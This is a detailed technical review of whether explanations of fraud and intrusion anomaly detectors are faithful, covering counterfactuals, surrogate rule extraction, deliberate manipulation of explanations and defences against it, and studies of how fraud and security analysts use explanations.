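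A guarantee that a counterfactual will stay valid when the model changes may cover only one kind of change. On breast cancer data, the counterfactuals from one method stayed valid after 94% of small random changes to the network's weights, but after only 11% of retrainings from a new random starting point. Kostrzewa and Zięba did not test anomaly detectors, whose thresholds and models of normal behaviour can also change, so a bank would have to measure how often counterfactuals stay valid after its own updates.

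Retraining is a much weaker objection when an auditor is investigating a past alert. The claim that an amount of 1.32 would have cleared the alert is about the detector that raised it, so later versions cannot make it false. A more robust counterfactual may even be less useful here. An amount of 1 would pass both versions of the detector in the example, but it would overstate how much the original payment had to change.

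## Do extracted rules describe the detector?

Unlike a counterfactual, a rule such as "alert if the amount is above 1.8 and usual spending is below 0.4" covers every payment that meets its conditions, so an auditor can check it against many records at once.

To extract rules, an analyst runs records through the detector and labels each one with the output, "alert" or "no alert". The analyst then trains a small decision tree on these labels instead of on confirmed frauds. Each path from the top of the tree to an end point, or leaf, is a rule. The tree is the surrogate, and its surrogate fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the detector, preferably measured on records left out of its training. If the tree is trained to predict the detector's raw score instead, analysts usually report R², where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than always predicting the average score.

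A tree like this is global, because it covers all the detector's outputs. Anchors is a local method that looks for one rule around one record. *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* (Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins, 2019) describes its search, which starts with rules that have a single condition. Anchors generates altered records that satisfy each rule and queries the detector to see how many keep the original output. It adds conditions to the best candidates until at least one is precise enough, then chooses the precise rule that covers the most records.

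The rule above is perfectly precise for the running example, because any payment that satisfies it scores at least 11.07, above the alert threshold of 9.21. But it covers only about 0.2% of the alerts that normal payments raise. The detector also flags payments outside the rule's limits. Raising usual spending from 0 to 0.5 would break the rule, but the payment would still score 12.89 and trigger an alert. Meeting the rule's conditions is enough for an alert, but a customer could easily think that breaking one of them would cancel it.

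Some rules shown beside an anomaly do not come from a surrogate. In *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation*, Jadhav, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) search for conditions that isolate an unusual financial statement from other statements. The search does not learn from a detector, so the rules describe what is unusual about the statement, and surrogate fidelity does not apply to them.

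### Boxes around normal data

Barbado and colleagues extracted rules from a one-class support vector machine, a detector that draws a boundary around the dense part of the data and flags whatever lies outside. Their rules mostly describe normal records, so that the conditions an anomaly breaks show what would make it normal. The version with the best coverage works like this:

1. Run the detector and separate the normal records from the flagged ones.
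2. Divide the normal records into two clusters and draw a box around each.
3. Keep any box that contains no flagged records.
4. Divide the records in the remaining boxes again, and repeat until every box is clean or the program reaches its limit.
5. Turn each box into a rule with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and delete any box that lies inside another.

If some features are categories, such as a vehicle's model, the method draws separate boxes for each combination of categories.

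The researchers tested this on six datasets, including call-centre and vehicle data from the telecoms company Telefónica. They extracted separate rules for normal and flagged records, and counted only rules with no exceptions in the data. The table gives averages over all these tests.

| Method | Number of rules | Conditions per rule | Share of records covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 287 | 29 | 83% |
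| Decision tree | 8 | 6 | 28% |
| Anchors | 20 | 3 | 14% |

The boxes covered far more records, but few auditors would read 287 rules with 29 conditions each. The tree's 28% also understates how well the tree copied the detector, because that figure excludes every leaf with even one exception.

Rules that have no exceptions are certain to match the detector only on the records used to make them. Barbado and colleagues consider it unnecessary to measure surrogate fidelity for such rules, but when they generated artificial records close to typical real ones, the boxes matched the detector on 58% of them and Anchors matched it on 35%.

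Boxes can also give conflicting reasons for one alert. In the running example, a payment raises no alert if its amount and usual spending are both between −0.2 and 1, or both between 1.2 and 2.2. The payment with an amount of 2 and usual spending of 0 is outside the first box only because of its amount, and outside the second only because of its usual spending. Both rules are correct, but the first suggests that the payment was too large and the second that the customer usually spends too little.

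### A surrogate that never alerts

Suppose a detector raises alerts on 200 of 100,000 payments. A surrogate that never alerts agrees with the detector on the other 99,800, so its surrogate fidelity is 99.8%, even though it contains no information about why the detector raised any of the alerts.

Precision and recall on alerts show the problem. Here, recall is the share of the detector's alerts that the surrogate also flags, and precision is the share of the surrogate's alerts that the detector also raised. Neither depends on whether the payments were fraudulent.

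| Surrogate | Detector's alerts matched | Extra alerts | Overall fidelity | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alerts | 0 | 0 | 99.80% | 0% | undefined |
| Broad rules | 160 | 240 | 99.72% | 80% | 40% |
| Narrow rules | 100 | 0 | 99.90% | 50% | 100% |

The broad rules have the lowest overall fidelity, although they match more alerts than either alternative. An auditor would also want to know which payments they wrongly flag. Among the 200 alerts and the 200 highest-scoring payments that did not raise one (the near misses), the surrogate that never alerts agrees with the detector on half. The broad rules agree on 90% if they flag none of the near misses, but on only 40% if they flag all 200.

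Testing on a balanced sample can hide the extra alerts. With 200 alerts and 200 randomly chosen other payments, the broad rules would wrongly flag less than one payment on average, so their precision would appear to be over 99%, when in use it would be 40%.

Surrogate fidelity can also vary across the data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network on California housing data from middle-income areas and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The R² between the surrogate's and the network's predictions was about 0.65 for middle-income areas and for the richest tenth, but 0.29 for the poorest tenth. Alerts tend to come from the edges of the data, so average fidelity over all records may be a poor guide to fidelity on alerts.

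One solution is to report surrogate fidelity for each rule. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about decision trees, labels each leaf with the estimated probability that the original model gives the same output there. A reviewer could then see, for example, that the rule for a particular alert matches the detector 60% of the time, even if the whole tree matches it 99% of the time.

The auditor should also check which part of the detector the surrogate copies. *UNAD+* (2026), a system for detecting unknown network attacks, includes a random forest that refines its results. The extracted tree copies only that forest, so high surrogate fidelity is not evidence that the tree describes the system's other stages.

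### What Trustee found in network detectors

Trustee is the best-known rule extractor for network security. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *AI/ML for Network Security* to check whether a model had learned accidental patterns in its training data. Trustee trains a decision tree on a random sample of records labelled with the model's outputs. It then finds test records on which the tree and the model disagree, adds them to the training data, and trains another tree. After a set number of rounds, often 50, it keeps the tree with the highest surrogate fidelity and prunes it to the few branches that cover the most records. It repeats the whole process, for example ten times, and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others.

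The trees exposed several artefacts. One intrusion detector relied on a packet's time-to-live value, a counter that routers lower as the packet travels. In the training data, attacks came from outside the network and normal traffic from inside, so the counter separated them. When Jacobs and colleagues tested the detector on real traffic from a university campus, it missed every denial-of-service attempt. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) found a similar shortcut in models trained on other data, and in that case LIME and SHAP identified the same feature as Trustee.

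Trustee also extracted a tree with three branches from Kitsune, an anomaly detector made of many autoencoders. The tree reproduced Kitsune's scores with an R² of 0.94 and relied on the number of packets in a given time. When the researchers spaced out the packets in a recorded attack, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell, in some cases to the level of normal traffic. The tree's rule implied this drop, so the test is good evidence that Kitsune responded to packet rate.

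Another of their tests is weaker evidence than it seems. A random forest appeared to recognise Heartbleed, an attack that steals data from a server's memory, by the size of the server's largest packet. The researchers generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with similar packet sizes but shorter connections. The forest missed all of them, so it had not learned to recognise the attack in general. But the extracted tree's main rule used only packet size, so it should still have flagged the new attacks. The forest must have depended on something else as well.

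Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues examined nine published network models, mostly with Trustee, and reported in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (January 2025) that none was credible. They traced every failure to the training data. They cautioned that they had mainly studied supervised models and that a decision tree cannot copy every model well.

### When Trustee and SHAP disagree

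Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of … Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied Trustee and SHAP to four intrusion detectors. For each of three groups of records, they calculated what share of the features on the records' path through Trustee's tree were also among SHAP's top features. The table shows the results for recorded traffic from the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices.

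| Detector | R² of full tree | R² of pruned tree | Agreement with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| HorusEye | −1.37 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| ENIDrift | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| HELAD | 0.00 | 0.00 | SHAP did not finish |

Kumar and Thing conclude that SHAP and the extracted trees agree for HorusEye and conflict for Kitsune and ENIDrift. But HorusEye's full tree predicted the detector's scores less accurately than a constant would have, and its pruned tree was a single leaf with no conditions. Because the tree fails to copy the detector, its agreement with SHAP is not evidence for either explanation.

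The Kitsune result is also doubtful. The paper gives Kitsune's scores for the three groups as 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.37, not the reported 0.17. The corrected average would put it almost level with HorusEye. Some of the disagreement may come from near-duplicate features, because Kitsune measures the same traffic over five time windows and groups it in several ways. SHAP's top three features were all packet counts, and the tree's top three included another packet count.

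The conflict is more convincing on a second dataset, CICIDS-2017, where the two methods disagreed for all three detectors. The full trees for Kitsune and ENIDrift reached an R² of 0.84 and 0.93 there, so the disagreement is less likely to come from trees that copied the detectors poorly. The methods still have different aims. A tree needs only enough features to reproduce the detector's outputs, so if two features carry the same information, it can leave one out, while SHAP may credit both.

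### Same outputs, different reasons

A surrogate can match every output in a test and still misrepresent what the detector uses. Jacobs and colleagues found a clear case in a neural network that separated traffic sent over a VPN (an encrypted connection through another server) from other traffic. The network read the first 784 bytes of each session, but a decision tree that checked only three of those bytes matched all the network's decisions on the test data.

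The three bytes distinguished VPN traffic only because most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, so the same position held different information. If the network had followed the tree's rules, replacing those bytes in the VPN sessions with values from other traffic would have made it misclassify every VPN session. Instead, its F1 score stayed at 0.955. It fell to 0.398 only when the researchers overwrote the first 128 bytes. The tree correctly suggested that the network relied on accidental differences between the recordings, but its rules included only a few of the many differences the network could use.

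An auditor might need to know only how the detector behaves, in which case a surrogate that gives the same outputs would be a sufficient explanation. The VPN tree does not refute this, because it matched the network only on the test records and not on the altered ones. A surrogate that matched the detector on every possible input would give the same result in every deletion test and for every counterfactual. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), a study of how to steal a model by querying it, notes that a single compact tree can sometimes reproduce a large forest exactly.

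The reply is much weaker if the surrogate and the detector agree only on records that occur in practice. Suppose a detector uses a customer's nationality, and every customer of that nationality chose a particular language in the banking app. A surrogate based on language would match every alert, but an auditor checking for discrimination would get the wrong answer. The surrogate and the detector would disagree only when a customer of another nationality chose that language.

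Two surrogate trees can match a detector exactly and still give different reasons for the same alert. Suppose a detector alerts on any payment with a new device or a foreign card. One tree checks the device first, and another checks the card first. Both match the detector on every possible payment, but if a payment has both features, the first tree gives "new device" as the reason and the second gives "foreign card". Correcting either one alone would not cancel the alert. A perfect surrogate can therefore predict what the detector will do, but one path through it is not necessarily the reason for an alert.

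Searching near the boundary could make a surrogate more reliable there. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) trains a tree to separate attack records from their counterfactuals and keeps the paths whose records are mostly benign. These rules summarise changes that made attacks look benign to the detector. They still need testing on ordinary traffic, which was not in the tree's training data.

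### Rules that do the detecting

Some recent systems avoid the copying problem by using the rules as the detector. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder to produce boxes around normal network traffic instead of an anomaly score. The boxes become rules, and the system flags any connection that fits none of them. It reached an F1 score of at least 98.79% on six public datasets. In the same paper, rule extractors designed for security disagreed with the detectors they were meant to describe on up to 7.17% of connections. With 100,000 payments and 200 alerts, a 7.17% rate would mean 7,170 disagreements, or about 36 for every alert.

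Rules like these are faithful to the detector by construction, but they may be hard to understand, and one dataset required 15,850 of them. Fu and colleagues explain an alert by listing which of the nearest rule's conditions the flagged input breaks. This method has the same problem as the two boxes in the payment example. The first box is nearer, so the explanation would give the amount as the reason and omit usual spending.

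*DeepWeave* (2026) builds rules into a neural intrusion detector. Removing all the conditions in an explanation, 2.4 on average, reduced the detector's probability for its original answer to 11% of its initial value. Removing SHAP's top feature left 91%, and removing its top ten still left at least 65%. The built-in rules were clearly better at identifying what the output depended on. However, the test used CIC-IDS2017, the dataset in which Jacobs and colleagues found the time-to-live and Heartbleed artefacts, so even a faithful rule might describe how researchers recorded the attacks instead of how real attacks behave.

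## Can explanations be manipulated?

The misleading explanations described so far arose by accident, but researchers have also produced them deliberately, mostly with credit, criminal-justice and image models. Several defences work in those settings, but each requires a particular kind of access to the model, and some conflict with what an anomaly detector is meant to do.

### Who could interfere

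In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) reviewed more than 50 papers and sorted them by whether someone changes the data, the model or the explanation. In fraud and intrusion detection, different people control each of these.

| Who acts | What they change | What the explanation would misreport | Who would be misled |
|---|---|---|---|
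| A fraudster | The record | Which parts of the record produced its score | The analyst who reviews it |
| The detector's owner, such as a bank or a vendor | The detector | Which features the detector relies on, for instance by hiding its use of nationality | Auditors, regulators, customers, and banks that bought the model |
| Whoever computes the explanation | The reference data, the method or its settings | How much each feature contributed to a genuine score | Anyone who relies on the printed reason |

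Studies generally find that a small change to a record or a model can greatly change the attributions while barely changing the model's output. Researchers have also manipulated counterfactual explanations of neural networks, though Baniecki and Biecek found few studies of this.

The person who computes the explanation may be able to manipulate it without falsifying anything. In the running example, the choice between two reasonable references determines whether all the credit goes to the amount or to usual spending. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. Someone with an interest in the result could compute several explanations and report the most convenient. As with counterfactuals, a bank can remove most of this freedom by fixing its choices in advance. A dishonest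 owner is harder to deal with, and most technical defences target that case.

### Keeping the queries realistic

An owner who wants to hide what a detector does can exploit off-data queries, because the detector's outputs for them affect the explanation but no real customer. The obvious defence is to send only realistic queries. Baniecki and Biecek describe a version of SHAP that takes replacement values from the neighbourhood of the record, and another that fills in absent features with "knockoffs", artificial values that imitate the normal correlations. A version of LIME lets the user set constraints that every altered copy must satisfy. All three reduced the effect of manipulation in their developers' tests.

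The auditor needs permission to query the detector and must know what realistic records look like. For the LIME version, an expert has to write the constraints by hand. For the SHAP versions, someone has to estimate how the features vary together, which can be harder than building the detector. If every query obeys the declared rules, the invariance theorem described earlier shows that the owner can't manipulate explanations through records that break those rules. The owner could still change how the detector treats records that obey the rules but almost never occur.

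Like conditional expectations, these estimates are least reliable for anomalies. A bank with 100,000 normal payments on file would have only about three that score as high as the example payment, and those might be unusual in different ways.

### Testing for suspicious answers

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) proposed an early way to catch a dishonest model owner. The auditor collects real records and the model's decision on each. When the explainer sends its artificial queries, the auditor compares the model's decision on each query with its decisions on the nearest real records. If these decisions differ unusually often, the model may be treating the explainer's queries differently from real cases. The auditor can then discard the suspicious queries, generate new ones, and recompute the explanation.

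The auditor needs to see only final decisions, not scores or the model's internals. But the auditor must obtain realistic records independently, and Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the owner does not know when the audit will happen or which explainer the auditor will use.

On three datasets covering credit, reoffending and local crime rates, the test distinguished every altered model from the unaltered ones. Any cut-off from 0.00 to 0.12 on the test's measure of suspicion worked with SHAP, but only cut-offs from 0.11 to 0.12 worked with LIME. LIME's queries are less realistic, so even the unaltered reoffending model scored 0.11, almost as much as the altered crime models at 0.12. An auditor with only one model to examine would not know where to set the cut-off.

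Discarding the suspicious queries repaired much of the damage. On the reoffending data, one alteration reduced the agreement between LIME's ranking and the features the model actually used from 0.31 to 0.10, and discarding the queries restored it to 0.31. However, this defence can make explanations of unaltered models slightly worse. On the crime data, it lowered agreement for the unaltered model from 0.21 to 0.16.

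An honest anomaly detector might well fail this test, because it is meant to treat unusual records differently from the normal records around them. In the running example, about 1% of normal payments raise an alert, compared with 79% of SHAP's queries when it keeps the amount at 2 and takes usual spending from other customers. Many of the queries that raise an alert would have nearest neighbours that raised none, so the auditor would count them as suspicious.

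Discarding every artificial query that raised an alert would also change the explanation. SHAP's attribution to usual spending would rise from −1.00 to about 7.7, close to the 7.53 that conditional expectations give. That is arguably a better explanation of this alert, but it doesn't answer the question the auditor asked. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test anomaly detectors, so nobody knows how often the method would wrongly flag an honest bank.

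### Using only recorded outputs

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid artificial queries altogether. Their explainer needs only a set of records and the outputs that the model gave for them. It works as follows:

1. Give each feature its own function, which turns the feature's value into a number.
2. Hide a random selection of features and predict the model's output from the sum of the remaining numbers.
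3. Adjust the functions to reduce the error, and repeat with other records and other hidden features.
4. To explain a record, report the number that each function gives for it.

The explainer never sends the model artificial records, so the model's behaviour on them cannot affect the explanation. An auditor who can see past outputs but cannot submit new records can also use this method.

Rawal and colleagues ran ten tests on credit and criminal-justice models that concealed their use of race or gender. Half of the models were designed to mislead SHAP and half to mislead LIME. In nine tests, the targeted method ranked the hidden feature first in no more than 5% of explanations. In the tenth, SHAP ranked it first in 35%. A third method, Rule of Thumb, ranked it first in 89.5% to 100% of explanations, including 100% in six tests.

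These models were unusually easy for Rule of Thumb because, on real records, each used a simple if-statement on one feature, which a sum of separate functions can represent well. The detector in the running example instead depends on whether two features match. If an auditor fits Rule of Thumb to the detector's scores on normal payments, hiding each feature half the time, the best possible fit gives the example payment 2.1 for the amount and −0.7 for usual spending. Added to the average score of 2, these predict a score of 3.4, which is below the alert threshold of 9.21. The payment's real score was 21.05.

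A sum of one function per feature cannot represent a mismatch between two features, so more data would not help. The auditor could at least notice the failure by comparing the predicted score with the recorded one.

Rule of Thumb also measures which features predict the output, and these may not be the ones the detector uses. For example, the earlier detector uses the payment amount as its score and ignores usual spending. When both features equal 2, the same fitting procedure would assign about 1.5 to the amount and about 1.1 to usual spending. SHAP with conditional expectations has the same drawback for an auditor.

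The method also depends on the records being complete and genuine. If a bank chooses which past decisions to hand over, it can influence the explanation without altering the detector.

Auditors without query access can instead train a "mimic" model on the recorded outputs and explain the mimic with SHAP. Whoever trains the mimic then has a lot of freedom to shape the explanation. Rawal and colleagues repeated a journalistic audit of Amazon's product rankings using two random forests that each predicted the rankings with 69% accuracy. Whether Amazon owned the brand accounted for 85% of the total feature importance in one forest but 26% in the other, where a column of random noise accounted for 23%.

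### A guarantee for detectors that vote

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. According to *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026), most earlier guarantees covered changes that alter the explanation but leave the prediction the same. *EnsembleSHAP* addresses cases where someone, such as a fraudster, alters a record to change the prediction and tries to keep the altered features out of the explanation.

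The guarantee applies to classifiers in which a base model classifies the same record many times, each time seeing only a random group of its features, and the majority vote decides the result. Each vote for the winning class is split equally among the features the model saw, and a feature's attribution is its share of those votes. The votes already exist, so the explanation adds almost no computing time.

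An attacker who changes a few features can influence only the groups that contain at least one of them. To reverse the majority, the attacker must win votes from those groups, which tends to raise the attributions of the altered features. Wang and Jia use this to derive a minimum number of altered features that must appear in the explanation. For example, if someone reverses the decision by changing up to three features, the guarantee might be that at least two of them will be among the ten reported. The guaranteed share of altered features rises with the number of features the explanation lists and falls with the number the attacker can change. Because the software samples the groups, the guarantee holds with a set confidence, 99% in the main tests.

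In experiments on film reviews with planted trigger words, the new method's top five words included 89% of the triggers, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison favours the new method because the researchers computed Shapley values for the base model, since computing them for the voting classifier would have taken too long.

A bank would have trouble using this guarantee. It covers alterations that reverse the decision, including those a fraudster makes to avoid an alert. But banks usually explain only alerts, so nobody would read the explanation that names the altered features. The guarantee also depends on comparing the altered record with an original, and there is no original if the fraudster created the whole payment.

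Voting may also miss the anomalies that are hardest to explain. In the main text experiments, each group contained 20% of the features. With 30 features, only about 3% of such groups would include both the amount and usual spending. If a payment is odd only because those two do not match, the votes from the other 97% of groups would label it normal and outweigh the rest. Larger groups would help the detector but weaken the guarantee. The guarantee also does not restrain a dishonest owner, who could build a different model. Wang and Jia leave guarantees for other types of model to future work.

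### From loans and photographs to anomaly scores

Baniecki and Biecek counted 11 studies of manipulated image explanations, eight of which used the ImageNet photo collection. The studies of tabular data mostly covered credit, income and crime. Only one of the studies they list used cybersecurity data.

How far these results apply to anomaly detectors depends on the weakness involved. SHAP with background rows queries any model with unrealistic inputs, so anomaly detectors share that weakness with credit models. Many of the results on image models instead rely on the slope of a neural network's output. Autoencoders also have such slopes and may be similarly vulnerable, but an isolation forest's score changes in steps instead of smoothly.

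*A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) reports the closest test in network security. It applied Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and a related method to neural networks trained with three intrusion datasets, some of them altered to hide a biased feature. According to the paper, manipulation is possible, but these methods resist it better than others because they use the model's internals instead of only querying it. They therefore require full access to the network. The datasets came from labelled attacks, so the study did not test explanations of an unsupervised anomaly score.

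Other work on intrusion detection uses explanations to catch altered records. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) trains an autoencoder on the SHAP values of clean records and flags any record whose SHAP values look unusual. This works only if tampering noticeably changes the explanation, which an attacker may try to prevent.

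*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses reconstruction errors, which are closer to a native explanation than post-hoc attributions are. When an attacker changed only the timing of packets to escape detection, the errors were concentrated in the timing features, while errors for clean traffic were spread out. The check measures the share of total error from timing features, so the defender has to know in advance which features an attacker will change.

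Nobody appears to have tested whether an owner could alter an isolation forest, an autoencoder or a density model to hide the reasons for its alerts, or whether these defences would reveal it. There is also no direct test on a working bank's fraud alerts. The evidence from other models shows that an auditor should not take an owner's explanations on trust, but it is not enough to estimate how often an auditor of an anomaly detector would be fooled.

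### When a bank blurs its own reasons

A bank may have an honest motive for making its explanations less exact, because a fraudster can learn from a faithful one what to change next time. The review *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (2024) notes that how well attackers can exploit explanations depends on the explanations' quality and on what the attackers already know.

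Adding random noise to explanations can make them reveal less. Gul and Homayounvala (2026), in *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, did this to protect privacy. They tested whether someone who sees a transaction's SHAP values can tell if the bank used that transaction to train its detector. For a gradient-boosted detector trained on card payments, the guesses were right 61.67% of the time, where chance is 50%. When three simulated banks each trained a model and combined the models, the accuracy of the guesses fell to 51.58%. Adding noise to the combined model's explanations lowered it to 49.75%.

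The noise left eight of the ten most important features in the top ten, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the original. The benefit of the noise is doubtful because the guesser's accuracy without it was already within the range expected from pure guessing. With 1,200 explanations, chance alone would move the accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points.

The noise probably distorts the explanation of a single alert much more than those figures suggest. Gul and Homayounvala first shrink each set of attributions so that none can exceed 0.8. Their formula then implies noise with a standard deviation of about 0.94 for each feature. If the bank added that much to every explanation, the noise would usually be larger than the attribution. The top-ten list could stay the same because averaging over many transactions cancels much of the noise, but an analyst or customer reads one explanation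 at a time.

The detector stays accurate because the noise is added after scoring. When the researchers added the same amount of noise to the detector instead, it did no better than guessing. Their results come from a single run on data with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, and the researchers did not measure how much a fraudster would learn about avoiding alerts.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes a way for lenders and insurers with rule-based models to explain decisions while revealing less about their rules. The method adds true but unnecessary conditions to the rule that determined the decision. Suppose a bank blocks every payment above $900 to a new payee. It could tell a customer that it blocked a payment because it was above $900, went to a new payee and was made after 10 p.m. This is accurate, since the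 bank would block every payment that fits the description, but it reveals less about the rule. The method chooses the extra conditions so that the description covers as few other cases as possible, within a limit on its length.

Zhong and colleagues call such an explanation completely faithful because its conditions guarantee the decision. But the condition on the hour fails a deletion test, because changing the hour would not have changed the decision. A customer would still naturally conclude that the payment would have gone through in the morning. The approach also requires a detector made of rules, so a bank with an autoencoder could not use it directly.

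With either method, the bank could send customers a narrow or noisy reason and keep the original attributions, with their settings, for analysts and auditors. An auditor who receives only the customer's version cannot tell whether the bank deliberately obscured the explanation or the explainer was unfaithful.

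## Would an analyst notice an unfaithful explanation?

An analyst usually sees only the record, the score and the explanation. The analyst can confirm that a payment was $900 or that the device was new, but not that either fact moved the score. An analyst's approval is therefore not good evidence that the reasons are faithful. In experiments, professional fraud analysts rated obviously irrelevant reasons poorly. Nobody appears to have tested whether they would notice a reason that is plausible but false.

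### Students judging alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP helps people tell correct alerts from false alarms. The 159 participants were mostly students, and the alerts came from classifiers that predicted income or school grades, not fraud.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten alerts twice, first with only the record and the classifier's confidence score, then with SHAP values added. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, and a further test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. In the second experiment, 57 people saw SHAP values for only some alerts. Again, neither accuracy nor mental effort changed significantly, and the timing data were inconclusive. SHAP was no more helpful on alerts where its attributions matched human intuition than on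 other alerts.

The attributions did affect how people reasoned. For one alert, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 with them. Students in the first experiment also wrote that they took an intuitive explanation as evidence that the alert was correct, and trusted the score less when the explanation seemed odd. Someone who judges alerts this way would trust a false but sensible explanation more than a faithful account of a detector's strange behaviour.

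### Fraud analysts reviewing real payments

Researchers at Feedzai ran two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed past payments to an online retailer, most of which were hard for the retailer's detector, a type of random forest, to classify.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had analysts review 1,300 payments, half of them fraudulent. The analysts were right 62% of the time with the payment data alone, 51% when they also saw the model's score, and 57% to 60% when they saw the score and an explanation. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models. Decisions took an average of 60 seconds with the data alone, 45 with the score, and 43 to 50 with the score and an explanation. Adding an explanation to the score made no significant difference to accuracy or speed.

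Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague, and used 500 payments per condition. They also measured lost revenue, counting a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value and a wrongly blocked payment as a loss of 0.8 times its value.

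Two conditions used fake explanations. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. The times in the table include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Correct decisions | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 77% | 49% |
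| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82% | 49% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 82% | 38% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 81% | 41% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83% | 39% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 83% | 39% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81% | 30% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding a real explanation did not significantly improve their decisions, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed them down. Yet the explanations tended to raise their confidence. The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, though the increase for SHAP was not significant. They had liked LIME least in the earlier experiment, where it gave the same feature in 90% of its explanations.

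*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar pattern outside fraud review. Showing people the AI's answer made them more accurate, but adding an explanation then made them more confident and no more accurate.

### Fake reasons

The analysts were less confident with the fake explanations than with real ones, and they rated the available information as worse than when they had no explanation. But they did not escalate more payments, and the lost revenue hardly changed. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the analysts could tell reasonable explanations from unreasonable ones but did not act on the difference.

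The share of frauds caught fits this conclusion less well. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 30% when the explanations showed irrelevant features. With about 75 frauds in each condition, that is roughly 37 against 23, a gap that chance would rarely produce in a single comparison. But the irrelevant explanations may not have caused the drop, because they came last, when the analysts were approving more payments than at the start.

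Since random features led to about the same losses as SHAP, a bank cannot treat its analysts' good results as evidence that its explanations are faithful. Neither experiment tested the errors a bank should worry about most, which are plausible reasons that the detector did not use. Anyone can see that the seconds in a timestamp are a poor reason to suspect fraud, but "unusually large amount" would seem reasonable even if the detector had reacted to something else.

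Interviews after the second experiment suggest that analysts would accept such a reason. One analyst paid more attention to explanations if they consistently fitted past experience, and another stopped using them if they made no sense. The analysts also asked to see how accurate the explanations had been on earlier payments, which would help because they cannot judge an explanation's accuracy from the current payment alone.

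### Security analysts

There is less evidence on security alerts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says that few studies examine how trust signals affect analysts' decisions. The user study for *ContextBuddy* (2025), a tool that helps people investigate intrusion alerts, used non-experts and left testing with real analysts to future work.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four styles of explanation with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. Accuracy was 65% with a display of the AI's confidence, 71% with a written rationale, 78% with a counterfactual, and 82% with a confidence display that could expand into a rationale. Trust rose in the same order. Participants were fastest with the written rationale, taking 17 seconds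 per alert compared with 21 for the counterfactual, but some novices accepted the rationale uncritically.

These results suggest that the way explanations are presented matters, and that letting analysts try out changes may be worth the extra time. They do not show that explanations are better than none, because every condition included one. Rajhans also did not vary whether the explanations were faithful, so the study cannot show whether security analysts would notice an unfaithful one.

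### When experts name the same features

Researchers often validate explanations by comparing the top features with those experts consider important. Kalakoti and colleagues compared theirs with five features their analysts had named as important for intrusion alerts in general. A program that printed those five on every alert would match the list perfectly without querying the detector, so the comparison measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

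The argument for this kind of validation has some merit. If experts know what makes an alert important, an accurate detector may well use the same information, and a faithful explanation would then include it. But a detector can also be accurate because of an artefact in its data.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* gives an example from simulated mobile payments. One feature compared the change in the sender's balance with the payment amount. The two figures matched almost exactly for 99.45% of frauds but only 21.3% of legitimate payments, probably because of how the simulator worked. With this feature and the sender's balances as inputs, the detector reached an average precision of 0.998, where 1 means that it ranks every fraud above every legitimate payment. Without the sender's balance fields, average precision fell to 0.768. An explanation that named the feature would have been faithful.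 A fraud expert might have approved of it, since checking that an account adds up sounds sensible, and that approval could have hidden the fault in the detector.

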